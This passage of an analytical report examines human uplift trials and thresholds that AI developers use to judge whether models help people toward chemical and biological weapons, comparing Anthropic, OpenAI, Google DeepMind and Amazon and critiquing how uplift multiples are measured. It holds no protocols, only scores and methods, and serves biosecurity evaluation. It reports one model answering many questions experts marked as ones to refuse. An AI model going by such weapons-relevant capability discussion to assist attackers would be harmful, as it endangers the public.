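That is well above the signal. The comparison would also be unfair, because it would be between people who had four days and a model and people who had two days and no model. It would count any benefit of the extra time as a benefit of Opus 4.5. The figure of 2.4 would be right for a two-day trial only if the extra days had not helped the people with the model.

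Using each trial's own control group is the right method, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the multiple itself may depend on how long people have. Suppose the rise in the control average from 0.27 to 0.34 was entirely due to the extra time. If time raises everybody's score by the same proportion, a two-day trial would have produced the same multiple of 1.97. But if it adds the same number of points to everybody's score, the assisted group would have averaged about 0.60 in two days, and the multiple would have been

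0.60 ÷ 0.274 ≈ 2.2

So Opus 4.5 may have stayed below the signal only because the trial was longer than the previous one. Anthropic had some reason to prefer the longer trial, since a state weapons program would not have a two-day deadline.

The same doubt affects the comparison between the models. Under the proportional assumption, Opus 4.5's users would have averaged about 0.54 in two days, only 4 points more than Opus 4's users, while under the other assumption the difference is about 10 points. The extra time may also partly explain the drop in critical failures from 8.36 to 5.8, because people had longer to find their mistakes.

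The extra time may also have mattered less than the number of days suggests. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that the Opus 4.5 participants had 16 hours for the task, spread over four days. It did not give the hours for the Opus 4 trial. If the Opus 4 participants also worked for 16 hours, over two full days, then the later group had more time to rest and think but no more time to work. The later control group's higher scores might then simply reflect better biologists, which would not be surprising with about ten people per group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's control group, for which Anthropic gave no time limit, scored between the other two control groups.

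### The decision on ASL-4

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3. The company determined that the model had not crossed CBRN-4, which concerns state weapons programs, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would like.

The trial was one reason for the doubt. Opus 4.5 did about as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, or slightly better, on most of the automated biology tests, yet Anthropic found it "meaningfully more helpful" to the experts than previous models. This is the best evidence in the 2025 cards that automated comparisons can miss differences in how much models help experts. It isn't conclusive, because the earlier models in the trial were Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had not tested Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 with people, and they might already have helped experts nearly as much as Opus 4.5.

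Other results pointed in both directions:

- A bioengineering and biosecurity expert who questioned Opus 4.5 for two days found some of its ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign.
- The model scored 0.73 on a set of basic bioinformatics tasks, above the 0.62 that human experts achieved on the same set. Anthropic had hoped to use a score below the human level as evidence against ASL-4.
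- It remained below the rule-out bar on three of the six computational biology tasks. Earlier models had already passed the bar on the other three.
- It scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the virology tasks. Anthropic wrote that these scores exceeded Sonnet 4.5's 0.89 and 0.88, which is true only of the second.

Anthropic's main argument against ASL-4 was that people using the model still made critical errors that left their protocols unworkable. It made the same argument in February for keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2. The argument has the same weakness here, perhaps a worse one, because a state program would have several specialists to check a protocol and a laboratory to find its errors. An average of 5.8 critical failures after 16 hours is good evidence that one biologist with Opus 4.5 can't write a working protocol in that time, but it is much weaker evidence about what a state program could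 do.

The trial also tested only part of what CBRN-4 covers, since the threshold includes designing novel weapons and the participants were reconstructing a known virus. More fundamentally, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know enough about state programs to work out which abilities would help them most, and access to the relevant information is restricted. This uncertainty shows in its system card, where Anthropic describes current models as "significantly far away" from CBRN-4 in one passage but warns in another that it may soon be impossible to clearly rule out that models have reached it. Anthropic said it would put more work into its threat models, tests and safeguards for this threshold.

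### A stricter mark for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept the virology test in 2026. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the test, still labeled ASL-4, and adds an uplift trial in creative biology. The fullest results are in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic did not release for general use.

Anthropic recruited PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defense. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Everyone had 16 hours over three days. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, with access to more tools.

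| | Protocols | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

(In November, Anthropic had given the Opus 4.5 average as 5.8. It did not explain the change.)

Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met one of the two thresholds from 2025, fewer than 4.5. By April, however, Anthropic was using a stricter threshold of fewer than 1.8, or 10% of the possible total instead of 25%. It explained that the protocol was for a known virus and had already been published. It no longer set a threshold for the multiple, and its written results for Mythos Preview do not include a multiple. It also did not mention that the model had passed the old threshold, or say whether it had chosen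 the new one before seeing the scores.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. Suppose, unrealistically, that each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others. With an average of 4.5 failures, the chance that a protocol contains none is

0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 180. With an average of 1.8 it is

0.90¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

or about one in seven. In practice the failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so flawless ones would be somewhat more common than this at either mark. But the old mark was clearly a long way from success. Even after passing it, nobody using Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol. The best attempt had two critical failures, no better than the best with Opus 4.6, and all but two had at least four.

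However, the new mark gives much less warning. A model that reaches it may already be helping some people write protocols with no critical failures, whereas the 2025 signals were meant to show that capability was increasing before it reached that point. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise those signals, but the revision would have been more convincing if Anthropic had reported the result against both marks.

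Crossing the old signal would probably not have changed any safeguards, because the trial's purpose had also changed. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1, and a higher one for novel weapons, called CB-2. In 2025 the virology trial was a test for ASL-4, and in November Anthropic used it to rule out that higher danger. In April 2026 Anthropic listed it as a test relevant to known weapons, which fits the task better but makes the trial mainly evidence about the lower danger. Anthropic was already applying strong safeguards against known weapons.

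Anthropic ran a separate trial for novel weapons, in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts graded the plans and found none that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They considered the results similar to those for earlier models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. But it acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" of the threshold, this model and many others already gave significant help to the people the threshold covers, by making them more productive. It planned to reword the policy to describe the larger change it was worried about.

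The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is cleaner than the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, because both groups had the same time limit. The earlier Opus 4.5 result is harder to compare. Opus 4.6 was newer, but its users averaged one more critical failure than those with Opus 4.5. They had the same 16 hours, but over three days instead of four, and they were different people. If conditions like these can reverse the order of two successive models, a difference of about one failure between separate trials is very weak evidence of a difference between the models.

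Each protocol that Mythos Preview wrote alone scored at least as well as half of the protocols that people wrote with its help. A PhD in biology apparently added little, at least for this task and these graders. If that holds for later models, Anthropic could learn much the same about written protocols without recruiting anyone, but not whether a person can recognize the model's mistakes.

### After Mythos Preview

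The list of evaluations for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, does not include the virology protocol trial. Anthropic used other tests with human participants instead. For catastrophic biological scenarios, it replaced biologists working alone with five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. It also ran a chemistry trial with seven PhD chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift in the chemistry trial, but a control group of three is too small for a precise estimate.

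The most worrying result came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a fictional engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

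Every pair in this exercise had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with nonspecialists, whereas an uplift trial compares people with and without help. Any figure for the model's contribution depends on the graders' estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. But the exercise better matches what Anthropic now wanted to know, since by June it had reworded CB-2 around whether a model can substitute for the scarce expertise that keeps people from developing novel weapons.

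Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the reworded threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore added classifiers that restrict advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and offered fuller access only to vetted users. Anthropic had also strengthened safeguards for Opus 4 a year earlier without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

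Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, whose system card is dated September 1, 2026. The exercise had five pairs this time, and the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. The reversal since June is weak evidence about the models because there were so few pairs. Biology experts who questioned both models rated Mythos 5.1 no more helpful than Mythos 5, and Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

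Anthropic did not run the protocol trial for Mythos 5.1 either. It stated in the same card that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This makes its August 2025 practice a general rule. Anthropic handled Claude Sonnet 5.5 similarly to Opus 4.1. It gave Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5 and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities.

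## What other developers did for their 2025 models

Anthropic seems to be the only major developer to have published a trial for a 2025 model that had novices, a control group and a model without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, but its participants used a product with the safeguards switched on. Google DeepMind drew on a laboratory trial that another organization ran. Amazon reported what it called uplift studies but described no control group.

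The Future of Life Institute's July comparison lists a trial only for Anthropic, with "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. It includes Anthropic's trial from May but not the two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the institute apparently counted only the newest models. The comparison does not include Amazon.

The institute's entry for OpenAI, "None", needs a qualification. On July 17, OpenAI published a study that compared how people with and without one of its products answered questions about biological threats. The institute may have finished its comparison by then. In any case, the study tested OpenAI's safeguards, so "None" is still right if it refers to trials of what an unprotected model can do.

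### OpenAI's test with novices

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that can browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether a novice could get dangerous help from it. Experienced testers with no background in biosafety first tried out the method. A vendor then recruited contractors with scientific and technical backgrounds outside biology.

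Participants spent at least a day getting used to the product and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent available. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long answers about one of two biological threats, and the rubric gave partial credit.

| | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quiz topic | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | +5.8 (−3 to +15) |
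| Second quiz topic | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | −0.9 (−13 to +11) |

(The ± figures are 95% intervals, and the ranges in the last column are rough calculations from them.)

These results are uplift multiples of 1.13 and 0.98. The group sizes suggest that each person took one quiz with the product and the other without it, which would mean there were about 86 participants and none answered the same questions twice. OpenAI did not say how it divided the participants, or whether the table combines both waves of testing.

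OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 to 16 points on these quizzes. It tested whether the gain was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. P-values this close to 1 are evidence that the gain was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, since a test of that claim would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large gain, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

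The reason people gained so little is less clear. The safeguards may have blocked the useful answers. The time limit may also have reduced the gain, because participants had only four to six minutes per answer and the product's main strength is slow, thorough research. A third group using a helpful-only version under the same time limit would have helped separate these explanations.

OpenAI described the exercise as an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance", which seems fair. Elsewhere in the same card, it relied more heavily on the finding that novices had not gained significant uplift, using it to argue that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous material from many separate answers. One-hour quizzes are weak evidence for this, since OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months.

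### Why OpenAI treated its models as "High"

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for models with "High" biological capability, meaning they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February, OpenAI warned in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were getting close to this level. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

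OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model over it, even if none looked important alone. Fortune (2025) reported that the model was the first product OpenAI had classified as High. Fortune also said the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, a claim OpenAI had said it could not establish.

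Quiz scores gave OpenAI little reason to change the classification. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's other models but fell short of the median PhD scientist, who scored 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested scored above a strong individual expert (63%), but none scored above the expert consensus (80%).

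People who worked with the model noticed more of a difference. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group found it about as capable as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on most tasks, but better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It answered four of ten very hard questions of this kind correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed, which favored the newer model. But the model seemed to change during testing and began giving quick answers without much research, which lowered its scores on two other tests.

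OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version and judge how much it would help different kinds of users. They saw substantial potential uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience, but thought beginners would still need practical skills and critical judgment. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a somewhat experienced person.

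This evidence doesn't fit the threshold very well, because the threshold is about novices and the experts expected people with training to benefit most. OpenAI could have tested novices directly by giving its contractors the helpful-only version, which it knew how to do from its January 2024 study. It did not explain why it used only the safeguarded product in 2025.

Not everyone saw the lack of a trial as a problem. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for classifying the product as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and recommended that other developers do the same.

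OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August with even less evidence of a change. SecureBio found the model about as capable as o3. OpenAI also wrote a new set of questions based on 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online, and GPT-5 scored one percentage point higher than o3. OpenAI said the model was still near the threshold, and that it was applying the classification mainly to prepare for more capable updates. Anthropic had given a similar reason for activating ASL-3 early.

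OpenAI reported no new test with novices for GPT-5 and again cited the July result as evidence that novices could gain little from the model. The result is relevant because GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent used the same monitoring systems. But GPT-5 was a different model with different safety training, and outside developers could build it into their own software, whereas the July participants had used ChatGPT agent through its website.

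### Google DeepMind's change of assessment

Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google DeepMind had made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first major model of the year, available without a model card, a document similar to a system card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and would publish a report. According to Fortune, OpenAI had also published its card for deep research weeks late.

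Google DeepMind's policy sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think, a new reasoning model, reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons in August. The company could not yet tell whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it released Deep Think with additional safeguards.

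Google DeepMind's assessment depended mainly on 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside, who worked through attack scenarios with the model. The company then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts disagreed about the chances of success without the model, but judged that it gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages.

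These were estimates of uplift, and nobody measured how well novices did. Such estimates can be far off. Virologists, for example, greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the 2025 laboratory trial. Overestimates err on the side of caution, but they are a poor substitute for a trial if a company wants to know how large the risk is.

Three months later, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold. It also wrote that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the critical level, but it did not describe that analysis.

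Only the older model, Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, even though Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on a set of laboratory benchmarks. This is at least partly because Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September. The new version, which the company considers better calibrated, gives more weight to expected real-world harm than to capability alone. The company kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway. Outsiders cannot tell how much Gemini 3 Pro staying below the threshold was due to new evidence and how much to the new definition.

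The new evidence that Google DeepMind considered included preliminary results from a randomized controlled laboratory trial with human participants. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. The description matches the trial that Hong and colleagues published the following February. They found no advantage for AI users on the main measure.

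We can learn little about Gemini 3 Pro from the study, because participants used older models, and not only Google's. By pooling results across tasks, Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI raised the chance of completing the core sequence by a factor of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the data are compatible with both no help and a doubling. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the results were for an earlier Gemini model, but still listed the trial among its reasons for seeing no evidence of dangerous uplift from Gemini 3 Pro.

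Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro included a comparison that was simpler than a trial with a control group. Experts tried to get useful help from the model at each stage of an attack scenario, then compared that help with a short summary of what a person could learn from the internet alone. They found minimal uplift, mostly time saved. The summary partly substitutes for a control group, but it shows what information is online rather than how much of it a novice would find and understand.

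Outside testers reached a similar conclusion for chemical and biological risks. They thought the model could save time for people with technical training, but gave little help to people with less training and sometimes hindered them. An uplift trial with both kinds of participants could have checked this. Google DeepMind said it was investing in laboratory trials because other tests leave a lot of uncertainty about real harm when tacit knowledge matters. This might also explain why it ran no written trials, but the company did not say so.

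### Amazon's "uplift studies"

In July 2025, Amazon's Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues reported in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that they had combined automated tests with independent "uplift" studies involving people to evaluate Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model. Amazon's safety framework defines uplift studies as controlled trials that compare a group with access to a model and a group without it.

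The biology study that Krishna and colleagues describe does not seem to meet this definition. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, chose 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Nova Premier answered them, and three experts scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Krishna and colleagues mention no novices, control group or comparison with the internet. The people in the study were graders, so its results cannot be converted into an uplift multiple.

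| Result for 120 questions | |
|---|---|
| Refused | 17% |
| Partly deflected | 18% |
| Answered directly | 78 questions |
| Answered although experts had marked them "Definitely Should Not Respond" | 44 questions |
| Average accuracy of direct answers | 8.7 out of 10 |
| Average completeness | 6.6 out of 10 |
| Average safety risk (lower is safer) | 4.2 out of 10 |

Nova Premier answered 44 (61%) of the questions that experts thought it should definitely refuse. This is a poor result for the safeguards, made worse by the accuracy of the answers. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons, but called the analysis limited and exploratory.

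Amazon released the model. Krishna and colleagues judged it safe for public release and wrote that outside reviewers agreed, given its refusals, content filters and monitoring. The conclusion about the threshold may be correct, since accurate but incomplete answers would still leave someone far from having a working weapon. However, the test could not show how far a novice would get by asking follow-up questions. It also used a model that still refused some requests, and a helpful-only version might have answered more of the questions.

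Nova Premier also did better than its predecessor on automated tests. Its score on questions about faulty laboratory protocols rose from 0.34 to 0.48, and its score on a harder, open-ended test of the same skill rose from 0.10 to 0.23. Amazon promised more rigorous studies for later models, with more questions, faster expert grading and isolated environments for testing what a model can carry out, but did not mention adding a control group. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* statement, part of an international transparency scheme, lists uplift studies among the methods the company uses "as appropriate", which leaves Amazon free to decide when to run one.

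### Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial at Meta or at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its comparison ends in July, so either company could have run a trial later. The lack of a known trial matters particularly for Meta, because people could download the Llama models it released in 2025 and try to remove the safeguards.

By late August, xAI was one of the four companies that Stein-Perlman counted as saying their models might have dangerous biological capabilities. SecureBio's scores, which OpenAI published in its GPT-5 card, suggest that xAI's Grok 4 had about as much biological knowledge as GPT-5:

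| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0% | 45.8% | |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 37.4% | |

Grok 4 scored clearly lower only on the last test, which covers knowledge that few scientists have. These scores don't measure how much either model would help a novice, but xAI had as much reason as OpenAI to test this.

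### What the thresholds required

The companies worry about similar dangers but define their thresholds differently:

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Obtaining and deploying a CBRN weapon, with significant help |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Severe biological harm, with meaningful help |
| Google DeepMind, before September 2025 | Attackers with few resources | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
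| Google DeepMind, from September 2025 | Attackers with few or moderate resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | Nonexperts | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |

Amazon's threshold looks the hardest to reach, because of the word "reliably". The model's help must also go materially beyond what people can get from public tools and research. If public tools include other companies' chatbots, a model could stay below the threshold because those chatbots are equally helpful. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in August by comparing its model with a baseline in which the attacker uses no generative AI.

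A written trial with novices is most relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, which concern how much a model helps people with little expertise. It is less relevant to Google DeepMind's newer threshold. Expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they could do, and no trial can measure either.

None of these companies needed a human trial to take precautions. When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it places the model in a formal category and adds safeguards. OpenAI acted on a recommendation from its internal safety advisers although it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May because it could not rule out the need for it. Krishna and colleagues say only that crossing a threshold at Amazon requires more safeguards or a pause, and they mention no rule for uncertain cases.

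The companies were more willing to explain why they withheld information than why they had not run a trial. Google DeepMind withheld its attack scenarios to prevent misuse, and OpenAI's public account of the safeguards omitted details that might help attackers. A company can publish group sizes and average scores without revealing such details, as OpenAI did for its novice test.

As with Anthropic's later models, a trial matters less once a company has decided to add safeguards. It would be more useful to a company that wants to show its model is below a threshold. Amazon concluded that Nova Premier was below one, and Google DeepMind eventually concluded the same about Deep Think, but neither company published a trial of its model.

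## How far the reported multiples can be compared

Anthropic published seven uplift multiples for models it released in 2025, ranging from 1.32 to 2.53. Three are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2.1, 1.53 and 1.32) and two are for Claude Opus 4 (2.53 and 1.82). One model can have several multiples because the result also depends on the participants, the task and the marking.

In the table, NR means not reported by Anthropic, and the dates are those of the system cards. Each control score in brackets is the assisted score divided by the multiple.

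| Model | Participants | Time | Grader | Control | With model | Multiple | Threshold | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Sepal contractors, number NR | 12 hours over 2 days | Deloitte | 24% | 50% | 2.1 | 80% average, set in advance; 2.8× and 5×, timing NR | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | Anthropic employees, number NR | 12 hours over 2 days | Deloitte | 27% | 57% | 2.1 | as above | ASL-2 |
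| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new rubric, May | NR | NR | Deloitte | NR | NR | 1.53 | 2.8× and 5× | already at ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May | Novices, 8–10 per group | up to 2 days, hours NR | Deloitte | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | 2.8× and 5× | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4, May | Novices, 8–10 per group | up to 2 days, hours NR | Deloitte | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 2.8× and 5× | ASL-3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, November | PhD-level experts, number NR | NR | NR (Deloitte rubric) | NR (31%) | 40% | 1.32 | NR | already at ASL-2 |
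| Claude Opus 4, November | PhD-level experts, number NR | 2 days, hours NR | NR (Deloitte rubric) | NR (27%) | 50% | 1.82 | NR | already at ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November | PhD-level experts, 10 with the model and 11 without | 16 hours over 4 days | NR (Deloitte rubric) | NR (34%) | 67% | 1.97 | above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | ASL-3 |

It is unclear whether the expert results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 affected those models' releases. Anthropic did not list an expert uplift trial among its ASL-4 tests in May. The table leaves out OpenAI's July test, which used short quizzes and a product with its safeguards on.

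### Multiples and points give different rankings

Two average scores can be compared as a multiple, as a gain in percentage points, or as the share of the control group's missed marks that the model's users gained. In May, for example, the control group missed 75% of the marks and Opus 4's users scored 38 percentage points higher, a gain equal to 51% of the marks the control group missed.

| Trial | Multiple | Gain in points | Share of missing marks gained |
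|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, novices | 2.53 | 38 | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, employees | 2.11 | 30 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal | 2.08 | 26 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, experts | 1.97 | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4, experts | 1.82 | 22 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, novices | 1.70 | 17 | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, experts | 1.32 | 10 | 14% |

Opus 4.5 ranks fourth by the multiple but second by either of the other measures. The multiple for experts using it was slightly lower than the multiple for people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, although the increase in points was larger.

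Two models tested against the same control group rank in the same order on every measure, so Opus 4 always ranks above Sonnet 4. The size of the gap, however, depends on the measure. Opus 4 added more than twice as many points as Sonnet 4, but its multiple was only about 1.5 times as high, because a model that gives no help has a multiple of 1, not 0.

In the expert trials, the gain in points rose by about half between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the multiple rose by only 8% because the newer model's control group scored higher. When the control score is low, small changes in it have a large effect on the multiple. If the control group in May had averaged 26% instead of 25%, Opus 4's multiple would have dropped by about 0.1, whereas one more point for Opus 4's users would have raised it by only 0.04. A gain of 30 points gives a multiple of 4 if the control group averages 10%, 2.2 if it averages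 25%, and 1.6 if it averages 50%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless recommend the multiple as the main measure of harmful uplift. They argue that it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare studies that score performance in different ways. If the control group scores zero, the multiple is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible.

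Multiples work well for success rates. If 1% of attackers succeed instead of 0.4%, there are 2.5 times as many successful attackers, which is what a government would want to know. Multiples work less well for partial credit, because zero on a rubric has no fixed meaning. (For a similar reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.) The infinite multiple is also a poor guide to the size of the effect, since it would be the same whether the assisted group averaged 1% or 80%.

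Points and shares have problems of their own. Suppose the May rubric had 100 marks and Deloitte added 50 more, either so easy that everybody earned them or so hard that nobody did. The plans themselves stay the same:

| Rubric | Control | With Opus 4 | Multiple | Gain in points | Share of missing marks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 marks | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 | 51% |
| With 50 very easy marks | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 | 51% |
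| With 50 very hard marks | 17% | 42% | 2.5 | 25 | 30% |

Marks that everyone earns lower the multiple but not the share, while marks that no one earns lower the share but not the multiple. Both kinds lower the gain in points, so trials with different rubrics can't be compared on any of these measures. The novice and expert trials also had different tasks, so the table of rankings can't show whether a model helps novices more than experts. The safest comparison available is between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, although the Sonnet 4 tested was an older snapshot.

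### What else moves a multiple

Besides the rubric and the time allowed, several less visible influences can change a multiple.

A trial's multiple may depend partly on how well its participants use AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. One interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for somebody who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. If the public is getting better at using AI, a trial repeated a year later with the same model could produce a higher multiple.

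Another interviewee pointed out that researchers often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it over the next few years. A trial measures current use, but a company deciding on a release wants to know about future use. Anthropic's trials measure only current use by people without coaching.

AI-written answers in ordinary search results can lower the multiple by helping the control group. If they raised the control average from 25% to 30%, Opus 4's multiple would fall from 2.5 to 2.1 even if its users wrote the same plans. They might also partly explain why Opus 4.5's control group did better than Opus 4's. McCaslin and colleagues suggest keeping the control group off certain search engines and websites. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested restricting laptops and letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

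Participants know whether they have the model, and those without it may try less hard, which would lower the control average and raise the multiple. Pay can offset this. McCaslin and colleagues recommend bonuses for reaching milestones, though bonuses also give participants a reason to cheat. Anthropic's system cards don't say what participants earned.

A developer can more easily control which version of the model is tested. One interviewee had seen a public model begin to refuse more requests while the team was still preparing its study. Anthropic can freeze a snapshot, but a snapshot may not match the released model. Anthropic judged from automated tests that its Opus 4.5 snapshot was equivalent to the final model, but thought its Sonnet 4 snapshot was probably weaker than the released one.

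### Standards for reporting a trial

Better reporting would let readers see these differences, though it would not remove them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) divides information about AI and biology tests into three tiers. The tier for public disclosure includes the profile of the participants, the models tested, the method of analysis and the study's limitations. Detailed methods and full threat models are for trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities are for private disclosure. The industry's own association therefore considered it safe to publish a profile of a study's participants two months before the Opus 4 release.

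McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, their standard for chemical and biological tests, in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a system card earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The criteria cover only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues give provisional advice in an appendix but no scoring system.

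*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* fills much of this gap with 33 guidelines. Several would make multiples easier to compare:

- Report the average, the standard deviation and the number of people for each group, and give a 95% interval for the effect.
- Use graders who don't know which group a plan came from, and report how well they agree.
- Check beforehand whether scores are likely to bunch at the top or bottom of the scale.
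- Avoid changing the marking partway through. If a change is necessary, report the results under both versions.

The framework also recommends planning studies to detect a fairly small effect, 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, at its stricter significance level of 0.5%. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting such an effect requires about 170 to 300 people per group. Recruiting that many is unrealistic for a two-day trial before every release, and unnecessary for an effect as large as Opus 4's. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it produces better studies.

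Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to include a third condition, the model working alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. Anthropic later did this with Claude Mythos Preview. They also want trials large enough for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest multiple that would be a safety concern, for example 5. Anthropic's written trials could not have found a multiple of 5, however many people took part.

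One proposal for models that come out too quickly to test is to predict the multiple from benchmark scores. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 suggest that this would be difficult, because the model's automated scores were a poor guide to how much it helped experts. Far too few multiples have also been published to support such a prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues found nine public studies of people using language models for harmful tasks, one of them on cybersecurity, and data had been released for only one of the nine, OpenAI's study from January 2024.

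### The May 2025 trial against the STREAM appendix

McCaslin and colleagues' provisional recommendations apply most closely to the May trial. They came out three months after it, so comparing the trial with them shows what information readers lack, but not whether Anthropic broke a rule.

| Recommended information | What Anthropic reported in May | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task, as far as is safe | An end-to-end plan, written in up to two days | Partly |
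| How the researchers chose and designed the task | Nothing specific | No |
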